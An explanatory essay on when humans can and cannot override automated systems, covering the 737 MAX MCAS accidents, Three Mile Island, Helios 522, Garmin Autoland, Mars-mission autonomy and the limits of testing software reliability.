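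The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find it and begin reading. It was of little use because one step required the crew to compare their airspeed indicators once the aircraft was steady and in trim, and MCAS prevented the aircraft from reaching that state. The cutout switches were on the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. While the first officer read, air traffic control gave the crew a series of new headings.

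Meanwhile the captain was successfully countering MCAS. It activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who had been busy with the checklist, without ever telling him about the repeated trimming.

In the minute that remained, MCAS ran the trim nose-down for a total of about 24 seconds, and the first officer ran it nose-up for about 10. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft still dived. The method had worked for the other pilot, but it failed within a minute of the first officer taking over because it depended on a skill that neither of them had put into words.

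### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

In an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told 737 MAX crews to treat this fault as a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. It added that they could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column. The Ethiopian first officer suggested using the switches. The timeline below uses flight data from the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) and counts time from the first activation of MCAS.

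| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −1:16 | Just after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumps, soon reaching 74.5 degrees; the stick shaker starts |
| 0:00 | First activation, for nine seconds; the stabiliser moves from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 0:14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 0:22 | Second activation; the captain interrupts it by trimming nose-up for nine seconds |
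| 0:38 | The crew use the cutout switches, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 0:43 | Third activation; the stabiliser does not move |
| 1:21 | The overspeed warning sounds at 340 knots |
| 1:47 | The first officer offers to trim by hand, and nine seconds later reports that it isn't working |
| 3:11 | The crew have restored the power, and make two brief nose-up trim inputs |
| 3:21 | Fourth activation, for five seconds; the stabiliser moves to 1.0 unit |
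| 3:44 | The recordings end |

The switches worked, since the third activation had no effect. But they froze the stabiliser at half its earlier setting and disabled the electric trim that could have brought it back, leaving only the hand wheel to move it.

Air loads on the tail made the wheel hard to turn because they press on the screw that the wheel drives. These loads increase roughly with the square of the airspeed. The aircraft was flying at 267 knots at the first activation, 332 knots when the crew used the switches and 367 knots just before they restored the power. For the same position of the tail surfaces, the loads were therefore about 55% higher at 332 knots than at 267 knots, and nearly 90% higher at 367 knots. Pulling the column back to hold the nose up added to the load on the screw. The Independent also says the manual trim failed because of the very high speed.

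Holding the column was exhausting. American certification rules set limits of 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a long one, but these pilots averaged 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. After the last activation, the dive continued despite a pull that the bureau puts at 110 pounds in its summary and 180 in its detailed account.

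Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, which is why the speed rose so far. The false sensor reading had also stopped valid commands from reaching the automatic throttle, without triggering an explicit alert. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. They also found Boeing's training for the new model inadequate, according to CAPA – Centre for Aviation's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX*. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance, and it supplemented its comments a month later (NTSB, 2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the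 design.

A crew that reduced power early and trimmed fully before using the switches could probably have recovered, so the American objection may be correct about this flight, but it is a weak defence of the design. Three crews met this fault in service, and the only one that landed had a third pilot in the cockpit. A designer who relies on an override needs evidence of how often ordinary crews will manage it, and showing that some crews could is not enough.

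### What the redesign changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In the new version, as Boeing describes it:

- MCAS activates only if both sensors agree;
- it activates only once in response to a false reading;
- pilots can always overcome its movement with the column alone.

The first change would have prevented both accidents, because the sensors differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian one. Two sensors are enough here because MCAS has something close to a safe state. The aircraft can fly without it, so the computer can turn it off when the sensors disagree, without determining which one is wrong. If both sensors failed together and agreed, the computer would still accept the false readings, as happened on the A320 at Perpignan.

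The other two changes matter in that case because pilots can hold the nose up against a single, limited movement for as long as they need to find the cause. Regulators also required simulator training and a working message to tell pilots when the sensors disagree. EASA went further and let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, so that it wouldn't distract them for the rest of the flight.

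### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails. Operators' skills fade through lack of use, yet operators receive the hardest cases because the machine has already handled the easy ones.

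Bainbridge also pointed out that a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. When it can no longer compensate, the operator suddenly has to take over a system that is far from normal. On the Lion Air flight, the captain's trimming similarly kept the aircraft level, so the first officer had little sign of how much work that took. For Bainbridge, the final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

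A supervisor who has lost track of what the machine is doing is *out of the loop*. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well 24 volunteers noticed failures in an automatic system that monitored the engines in a simple flight simulation while they steered and managed fuel. The volunteers noticed 33% of the failures when the system's reliability was constant and 82% when it kept changing, presumably because they had learned to keep checking. This suggests that people watch a machine less carefully when it behaves consistently, which is awkward for designers.

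In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues looked for the same pattern in earlier experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when it failed. These losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. On a leaking spacecraft, that would mean selecting which hatch to shut rather than only calculating the reserve time. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubt that the meta-analysis holds for complex work applies here too.

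Studies of automated driving have produced far more data on takeovers. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 of them and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request or an emergency. That average is close to Boeing's three seconds, but it measures only a driver's first action, such as braking or grasping the wheel. The Lion Air captain's first action was just as fast, but the diagnosis was slow, and a driver who sees a stopped lorry ahead hardly needs to make one.

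Experiments with airline pilots suggest that thinking skills fade before manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic aids switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling were mostly sound, even when they had little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. EASA's simulator studies of 2025 used more realistic emergencies after long periods of solo flying, but none involved an error by the automation itself, so they show little about how quickly a pilot would notice one.

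### Training, displays and the cliff edge

Practice with failures helps reduce overreliance on automation. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults for them. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could make mistakes, but they still did not check everything they should have.

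The practice also has to be unpredictable. Casner and colleagues reported in 2013 that airline pilots handled stalls and engine failures smoothly when these were presented as in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. Training can also lapse. Pilots of the previous 737 learned the runaway-stabiliser procedure by heart, but according to KNKT the course for moving to the MAX did not repeat it, and nothing in the cockpit connected the symptoms to it.

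Better displays shorten the time people need to diagnose a problem. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose using sensors and computers mainly for such displays. For example, they suggest a car that shows the driver how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing, instead of one that keeps its own distance. The driver stays in control, keeps practising, and has nothing to take over if the display fails.

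Under the "cliff-edge" principle, designers should wait until a machine can do a task completely, then automate it all at once. On this view, the worst systems are those in between, which work well enough for people to rely on them but still need people as a backup. The principle exempts small tasks that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability, such as stability control in a car.

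The principle suits driving, because people can go on driving until the technology is ready. Even there, Young and Stanton acknowledge the objection that cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, so holding them back could mean more deaths. The principle suits a spacecraft less well, because nobody can remove carbon dioxide from the cabin air by hand while waiting for a perfect controller. The crew will have to supervise an imperfect one.

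### Three Mile Island

People can also override a machine quickly and successfully but be wrong to do so. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure in the cooling system, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

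A presidential commission reconstructed what followed. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators concluded that it had closed. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps correctly started automatically and injected some 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and they had been trained never to let this tank fill completely.

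The level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had too much water. Two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, they shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made it harder to spot the mistake. The valve stayed open for over two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

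The commission concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They had plenty of time and working controls, but they misdiagnosed the problem, so a faster or stronger override would only have helped them do the wrong thing sooner. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977, when they reduced emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. Their reactor was at low power and suffered no damage, but the warning from that incident never reached Three Mile Island.

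American regulators still let operators stop the emergency cooling pumps, but new procedures required them to keep the pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point. Plants installed displays showing how far below boiling the water was, so operators no longer had to infer the state of the reactor from the level in one tank.

### NASA's rule and its exception

NASA has to guard against both a crew that can't stop the software and a crew that stops it wrongly. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the agency's rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit, except for the Orion capsule and its rocket, which a separate NASA document covers. These rules also let the crew override high-level software, on the same condition, that the "transition to manual control of the system will not cause a catastrophic event".

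The exception applies even if the computer is making a mistake. NASA leaves each programme's managers and technical authorities to decide how the rule applies, so they have to estimate beforehand how long a handover takes and what can go wrong in the meantime. Boeing made such an estimate when it relied on a figure of three seconds.

NASA also requires that the crew be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight controls directly. A crew that can only choose among options offered by the guidance does not have manual control by NASA's definition. The crew also need displays or windows that show them what the craft is doing. NASA accepts that manual control may gain nothing during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch from Earth, because the limits on the rocket's path are so tight that a pilot could only follow the computer's instructions.

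To guard against the opposite danger, NASA requires the spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, such as brushing the wrong switch, even when some other part has already failed. The operators at Three Mile Island, however, turned down the pumps deliberately, for a reason they had learned in training, so tolerance of a single slip would not necessarily have saved their reactor.

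## What happens when nobody can intervene

An override is useful only if somebody is able to use it, and nobody was for most of Helios Airways flight 522 on 14 August 2005. The Boeing 737 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague, with a planned stop in Athens. The cabin pressure selector was set to manual instead of automatic, and the pilots missed this during three checklists, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The cabin air thinned as the aircraft climbed.

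*Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by the Greek investigation board AAIASB, records that a horn sounded at 12,040 feet to warn of low cabin pressure. The 737 used the same horn for take-off configuration warnings, and the captain told the airline's operations centre that he had one of those. He also reported a problem with the equipment cooling. A ground engineer asked the right question, which was whether the pressurisation panel was on automatic, but the captain replied by asking where the cooling circuit breakers were. His last transmission ended less than eight minutes after the horn sounded, as the aircraft passed 28,900 feet.

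The autopilot kept following the programmed route. The aircraft levelled off at 34,000 feet, flew to Athens and followed the path of a standard approach, but it passed over the airport without descending because nobody had selected a lower altitude. It then entered a published holding pattern.

Two Greek fighter pilots caught up with the aircraft on its sixth circuit. They saw an empty captain's seat, a figure slumped over the first officer's controls, and passengers sitting motionless in oxygen masks. On the tenth circuit, someone not wearing a mask entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat. The left engine ran out of fuel at about the same time. The cockpit recorder picked up a weak mayday call. The right engine stopped ten minutes after the left, and the aircraft hit a hillside, killing all 121 people on board.

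The autopilot kept the aircraft on course for almost two and a half hours after the captain's last transmission. It could change the heading but had no authority to choose a new altitude. At about 10,000 feet, the people on board could have breathed the outside air, and a descent in the first few minutes might have revived the pilots. The aircraft had a sensor that detected the thin air and an autopilot that could fly a descent, but no function that started a descent in response to the sensor.

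Keeping the plane on course can be enough if nothing is wrong in the cabin and a fit pilot is on the way. On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa A321 left the cockpit over northern Spain, and 36 seconds later his co-pilot had a seizure. Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval* reports the Spanish investigators' finding that the co-pilot involuntarily switched off one of the flight control computers and pushed a rudder pedal with up to 488 newtons (about 110 pounds) of force. The autopilot corrected the resulting roll and held the route and altitude for ten minutes with nobody supervising it.

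The captain, meanwhile, was locked out by the same kind of door that had kept out the Germanwings captain. He tried the normal entry code five times before using the emergency code, which opens the door after a delay unless somebody inside blocks it. The co-pilot partly recovered and opened the door before the delay ended, and the captain landed in Madrid. The outcome depended partly on luck, because in two of three similar cases the investigators examined, the ill pilot's movements had disconnected the autopilot. In both, a colleague was sitting alongside to take over.

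### Emergency autoland, step by step

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, built Autoland for flights on which no other pilot can take over. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the idea to a Learjet that lost cabin pressure in 1999 and flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive. It crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. Garmin began test flights in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016 and obtained certification in 2020.

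The system works in this order:

1. It starts when a pilot or passenger presses a button, when the pilot has not touched the controls for a certain time, or when a related function, Emergency Descent Mode, has been responding to low cabin pressure for a sustained period.
2. It engages the autopilot and automatic throttle, and holds the wings level or climbs away from nearby high ground while it calculates a route.
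3. It chooses an airport by comparing factors such as the runway's dimensions, the wind and any rain or snow, using weather data it receives by radio.
4. It broadcasts its position and intentions in a synthetic voice, on the emergency frequency and on the airport's own.
5. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, flies the approach and touches down.
6. It steers along the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

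Garmin lets passengers talk to air traffic control through a touchscreen, partly to keep frightened passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the button that disconnects the autopilot. A pilot who recovers can press that button to cancel Autoland and take back control. If only passengers are awake, the system has nearly full control, because the people who could stop it don't know how to fly the aircraft.

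Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. It will land even if a vehicle is on the runway, so its safety depends partly on controllers hearing its broadcasts and clearing the runway.

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, but they rely on two or three copies of the important equipment and special radio beams at the airport. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that holding Autoland to the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would have kept it out of most small aircraft. Because the system was for emergencies in which the pilot could do nothing, regulators agreed to relax some requirements, though neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which.

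A calculation with invented figures shows why they could accept this. Suppose Autoland fails once in 1,000 landings, and a pilot flying alone becomes incapacitated once per million flight hours. A rescue would then fail once per billion flight hours, which matches the airliner standard even though the system is far less reliable than an airliner's. But if healthy pilots who would crash once in 10,000 manual landings used the system instead, their risk would increase tenfold. The case for the lower standard therefore depends on who is in the cockpit, and the first real emergency involved people the designers had not planned for.

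### The landing of 20 December 2025

A Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it rapidly lost cabin pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there safely.

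On the way, the Autoland system announced "pilot incapacitation" and the minutes until landing, according to recordings described in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. Both pilots were conscious. The system had detected that the cabin air was too thin for people without masks, and it announced the likely result, incapacitation, as a fact without having measured the pilots' condition. Another pilot in the area heard one of the crew speak briefly on the emergency frequency, apparently through a mask. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic.

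The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the crew chose to leave the system on and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud, over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which did not let the pilots take back the radio while the system kept flying. The Air Current reports that they could speak only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland, which would have given them all of the work at once.

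The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. American law lets the pilot in command break any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the company relied on this provision. Some pilots praised the crew's decision, and others condemned it.

The decision seems defensible given what the crew knew, but the manual left out things that a supervisor of the system needs to know. It describes Autoland only in outline and does not mention that the system cannot go round. If something had blocked the runway, two pilots watching the approach might have waited for it to do so. The manual also covers only faults that follow an accidental activation or appear before a flight, and The Air Current could not establish that any operator had written formal training for pilots supervising the system. Garmin had designed Autoland for a cockpit with no working pilot, and so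 had paid less attention to what a working pilot would want.

Straub accepted that Garmin was learning from the event. A spokeswoman quoted in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) said the system had performed as expected. The statements are compatible because the equipment worked but the assumption about the crew was wrong.

The FAA opened an investigation (AvBrief, *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*), and the National Transportation Safety Board said it was collecting information to decide whether to open one. Neither appears to have published a finding. In mid-October 2026 the system was in more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). A day later, Daleo (2026) wrote in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that the Colorado landing was still the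 system's only recorded use in a real emergency. One success is very weak evidence of how often the system would fail.

### A leak on the way to Mars

The King Air's pilots could have asked a controller for help within seconds. A crew on the way to Mars will be awake and trained, but people on Earth will hear of an emergency too late to intervene. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) states that a radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and up to 22 minutes to reach Mars. *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles* (Watson, Johnson and Trevino) allows 41 minutes for a response when the one-way delay is 20 minutes, which leaves people on Earth one minute to think.

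A leak shows what can happen in 41 minutes. Suppose that a meteoroid makes a hole of one square centimetre in a cabin of 100 cubic metres, which starts at 101 kilopascals (kPa), the normal pressure at sea level. Air rushing into a vacuum reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest part of the hole and passes through no faster than that, a condition called choked flow. The rate of loss then depends only on the pressure still in the cabin. If the temperature stays constant, the time to fall from pressure P₀ to pressure P is:

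t = V ÷ (A × c) × ln(P₀ ÷ P)

V is the volume of the cabin and A is the area of the hole. For air at 20°C, c is about 199 metres per second, or 58% of the speed of sound. The first part of the formula comes to 84 minutes. Multiplying that by ln(101 ÷ 70), or 0.367, gives 31 minutes for the pressure to fall from 101 to 70 kPa.

| Minutes after the leak begins | Event | Cabin pressure |
|---|---|---|
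| 0 | The ship reports the leak | 101 kPa |
| 20 | The report reaches Earth | 80 kPa |
| 31 | The cabin air is as thin as outside air at 10,000 feet | 70 kPa |
| 37 | The pressure reaches the 490 mmHg limit used on the ISS | 65 kPa |
| 41 | The first reply reaches the ship | 62 kPa |

A real hole has rough edges and lets out somewhat less air. If it let out 85% as much, the pressure would take 36 minutes to reach 70 kPa, which is still too soon for a reply.

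The crew or the ship therefore has to deal with the leak. This is one of the easier cases, because engineers can foresee leaks, write a procedure for them and let the crew practise. A slow problem, such as a gradually clogging filter, can wait for advice from Earth. Wu and Vera are more concerned with faults between these two, which have no written procedure and whose consequences are too uncertain for the crew to leave them alone for 41 minutes.

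### Four people in place of seventy

Today, mission control handles such faults. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counts about 70 flight controllers for the ISS across three daily shifts. They cover 22 specialities and have about 660 years of combined console experience, and more than 30 engineers support them from another room. A Mars crew would probably have four members, so each would have to master five or six specialities to cover the same range.

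A Mars crew would need these skills fairly often. The ISS has averaged 1.7 incidents a year that required urgent diagnosis, and 29 alarms a year that required immediate action to avoid injury, death or damage. At those rates, a three-year mission would have about five urgent incidents and 87 alarms. A Mars ship would be smaller than the station, so it should have fewer parts that could fail, but it would receive no spare parts, and the crew could not come home early.

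When something fails, flight controllers work out how soon it will do harm, which further failure would be worst, whether several alarms have one cause, and which other readings would confirm their theory. They also follow each step of the crew's repair to catch mistakes. Written procedures are a poor replacement because, as Vera puts it, they are "one failure deep". An astronaut who follows the procedure for a failed pump may make matters worse if the power supply has failed too.

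Vera proposes that the ship automate as much as it safely can and involve people when it can't. The crew would act as extra sensors, since they can smell smoke or hear a bearing grinding, and would solve problems that nobody foresaw. People on Earth would handle everything that is not urgent. The crew would also need a way to inhibit the automation, which Vera lists among the capabilities still missing. Watson and colleagues similarly let the ship revise its own plan as equipment fails, but require the crew's approval for changes to the mission's objectives or the limits that protect the crew.

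This division is weakest when a fault is unforeseen. Wu and Vera reported on a NASA meeting in 2018 at which specialists concluded that the available software could solve only problems similar to earlier ones, and that people handled the rest. That conclusion was about the technology of the time and may not hold for newer AI systems. But the software will have to work with the computers and data on the ship, and NASA would have to find out before launch whether it can handle faults its designers never imagined.

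### Managing an empty ship

For part of the mission there may be no crew on board either. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) studies a ship that waits in orbit around Mars while its crew work on the surface. The ship has to be in good order when they return, but while they are away it can exchange only a little data with Earth.

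NASA engineers call the period when a spacecraft has no crew aboard "dormancy", although most of its systems keep running. Life support is the main exception, because nobody needs it. Many faults are also less dangerous without a crew. A failed carbon dioxide filter might kill a crew within days, but in an empty cabin the repair can wait. A machine could reasonably have more authority during dormancy, since a mistaken action endangers equipment before people. However, the crew will need that equipment to get home.

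The study's most important measure is *time to criticality*, the time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm to the ship's operation if nobody intervenes. People on Earth can keep the decision if this time is longer than the wait for instructions. Otherwise, the ship needs the authority to act. Designers can lengthen the time to criticality. In the leak example, the same hole in a cabin of 300 cubic metres would take 92 minutes to lower the pressure to 70 kPa, long enough for two exchanges with Earth. Better materials, simpler connections between systems and automatic first responses can also lengthen it.

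On the ISS, astronauts take samples, look behind panels and turn valves by hand, while people on the ground do nearly all the data analysis. An empty ship must do both jobs automatically. Badger and colleagues consider robots that carry sensors from place to place, and compare fitting a motor to every valve with sending a robot to turn ordinary valves. The motors would add weight and more parts that need backups. The researchers also conclude that the ship needs a *vehicle system manager*, a program that assesses the condition of the whole ship, responds to faults, makes plans and issues commands.

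### Falling back in stages

NASA engineers built a prototype of such a manager for Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put near the Moon. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues tested it on one important manoeuvre, an engine burn to change the station's orbit. The example shows how redundancy, a preset plan and dropping less important work can function together.

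The main engine can complete the burn in four minutes. It has two independent control paths, so it remains usable if one fails. The manager reports a single path failure as a loss of redundancy, and reports a loss of capability only when both paths have failed. It can try up to three times to clear a fault, and treats the fault as permanent if it persists.

If the main engine fails, a set of weaker engines can do the same job in an hour. They must be warm before they can fire, so heating starts 90 minutes before every burn, even when nothing has gone wrong. This usually wastes some power, but if a fault were discovered two minutes before ignition, there would be no time to warm them.

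The longer burn disrupts everything scheduled after it because it turns the station to an angle that heats or cools it unevenly. The rules allow this for no more than two hours at a time, with ten hours between periods. The manager's planning program therefore moves the later experiments. If it cannot fit everything in, it drops the least important preference, such as running an experiment while a large antenna on Earth is in view. The station reaches its new orbit but may lose some scientific data. Engineers call this graceful degradation, in which a system loses its least important functions first instead of failing all at once. The power controller in NASA's earlier test of a simulated habitat similarly switched off low-priority equipment.

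The prototype detected the faults and produced a new plan in every scenario. But people had written the original plan, so the program only had to repair it. The model contained four possible faults, all of which the program could identify unambiguously, and none affected the backup engines. The test shows that the parts of such a manager can work together, but it does not show what the manager would do if the backup engines also failed.

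### When the command has no way through

People may be unable to intervene even when they are nearby and watching. On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the ISS, and about three hours later its thrusters unexpectedly started firing. Vladimir Solovyov, a senior Russian spaceflight official, blamed a brief software failure that triggered a command to pull away from the station.

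Controllers could not immediately shut off Nauka's thrusters, even though the signal delay was negligible and mission control was fully staffed. The module could receive the necessary commands only when it was in range of a ground station in Russia, and the next pass was more than an hour away. When the ISS began to turn, controllers fired thrusters on another Russian module and on a docked cargo ship to oppose the movement, until Nauka's thrusters stopped. Nobody was hurt. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, later said the station had rotated about one and a half turns.

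Ground controllers had an override command but could not send it to Nauka during that hour. The station's separate thrusters limited the damage because they did not depend on Nauka's software or its radio. A designer who relies on a command from the ground has to ask when the link will be available and what will counteract the fault until then.

Operators of remotely piloted aircraft prepare for this problem on every flight by loading a lost-link plan before take-off. Typically, the aircraft continues for a short time in case the signal returns, climbs or flies to a point where reception should be better, circles there, and then flies to a chosen landing site. In the United States it can also transmit transponder code 7400 to tell controllers that its pilot has lost the link. The plan should be predictable, so that controllers know which airspace to clear. It also needs a final step after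 circling, unlike the programmed route that Helios 522 followed, which ended in a holding pattern.

The waiting time before the plan begins is another threshold. If it is too short, a momentary loss of signal sends the aircraft off its route, but if it is too long, the aircraft may fly into weather or traffic that its pilot would have avoided. The choice will matter more if companies move pilots out of the cockpit. Reliable Robotics, which is automating a small cargo aircraft, expects its pilot to work from the ground eventually, according to The Air Current. A lost link would then cut the aircraft off from its only pilot.

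When nobody can intervene, a ship in open water can usually stop or hold its position. In a narrow channel, a stationary ship may drift aground or get in the way of others, so it may be safer to continue slowly to a waiting area. The best fallback can change during a voyage, so the controller needs an up-to-date one for each stretch of water.

Uncrewed space probes usually have a safe mode, in which they shut down everything inessential, turn their solar panels to the Sun or their antenna to the Earth, and wait for instructions. In July 2023, controllers mistakenly sent Voyager 2 a command that pointed its antenna two degrees away from Earth, and lost contact. The probe was already programmed to correct its aim several times a year, and the next correction was due in October. Controllers got a command through in August, but if they had failed, the October correction would probably have restored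 the link.

An automatic fallback on Voyager 2 did harm in 1978. The probe carries a timer that switches to the backup radio receiver if no command arrives for a week, on the assumption that the main receiver has failed. That April, controllers were busy with Voyager 1 and forgot to send anything, so the timer ran out and the probe switched to its backup, which turned out to be faulty. The probe later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good, and controllers have had to work with the damaged backup ever since.

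The timer could not distinguish a broken receiver from silence on Earth. A Mars ship would have the same difficulty, because the Sun comes between Mars and Earth roughly every 26 months and disrupts radio contact for about two weeks. Its designers can put these periods in the ship's calendar, but they cannot use the probe's safe mode, because a crew will still need air while the ship waits for instructions.

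## What testing can show about a system's safety

A ship carrying a crew to Mars needs a life-support controller that almost never fails, and its builders would want to know the controller's failure rate before launch. Running the controller and counting its failures would take too long to be practical, because life-critical systems need such low failure rates.

### One in a billion

Regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, meaning a failure that would stop the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. They based this target on past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or about one every ten million hours. Dividing that rate equally among an assumed 100 or so catastrophic failure conditions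 per aircraft gives a limit of about one per billion hours for each.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the figure reasonable, though it looks extreme, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years.

They also note that the target excludes software faults. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a program's faults don't change with use. The program fails when an input triggers one of them. Inputs vary unpredictably, so the failures do too. A program therefore has a failure rate, but it can be very hard to determine. The aviation software standard gives no guidance on predicting the rate from development records. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, that "currently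 available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

The standard instead sets out how developers should specify, review and test their software, and requires more where a failure would do more harm. A certified flight control program therefore comes with a record of how it was built, but no estimate of its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee extremely reliable software.

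### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a target, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at exactly the target rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 units running continuously |
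|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | About 340 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the test time needed rises from 3 ÷ λ to about 4.7 ÷ λ, provided nobody changes the program. Engineers would normally correct the fault, but a correction can introduce a worse one, so they would need a long new test to gain confidence in the corrected version.

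*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers ways to avoid such long tests, including extrapolating from the faults already removed. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs per second, finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years.

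Fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that show up most often are found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers are unlikely ever to find one of these faults, and removing one barely improves the program.

### Separate programs that share mistakes

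Engineers can calculate very low failure rates for hardware without testing for them directly. They measure how often one part fails and multiply the probabilities for several independent parts, as in the calculation for three angle-of-attack sensors. *N-version programming* applies this idea to software. Several teams each write a version of the program from one specification, and the computer accepts the answer that most versions give.

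Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each running once a second and giving a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two are wrong together is about 1 in 93 million per hour. But if all three contain the same flaw and no other, voting among them doesn't help, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 280 per hour.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working alone, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly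 tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two test cases, eight programs failed at once.

Multiplying two programs' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. In a million tests of two programs from different universities, one failed 323 times and the other 936 times. Multiplying their failure rates predicts about 0.3 joint failures, but there were 323. The second program failed every time the first did, so it could not have corrected any of the first program's errors.

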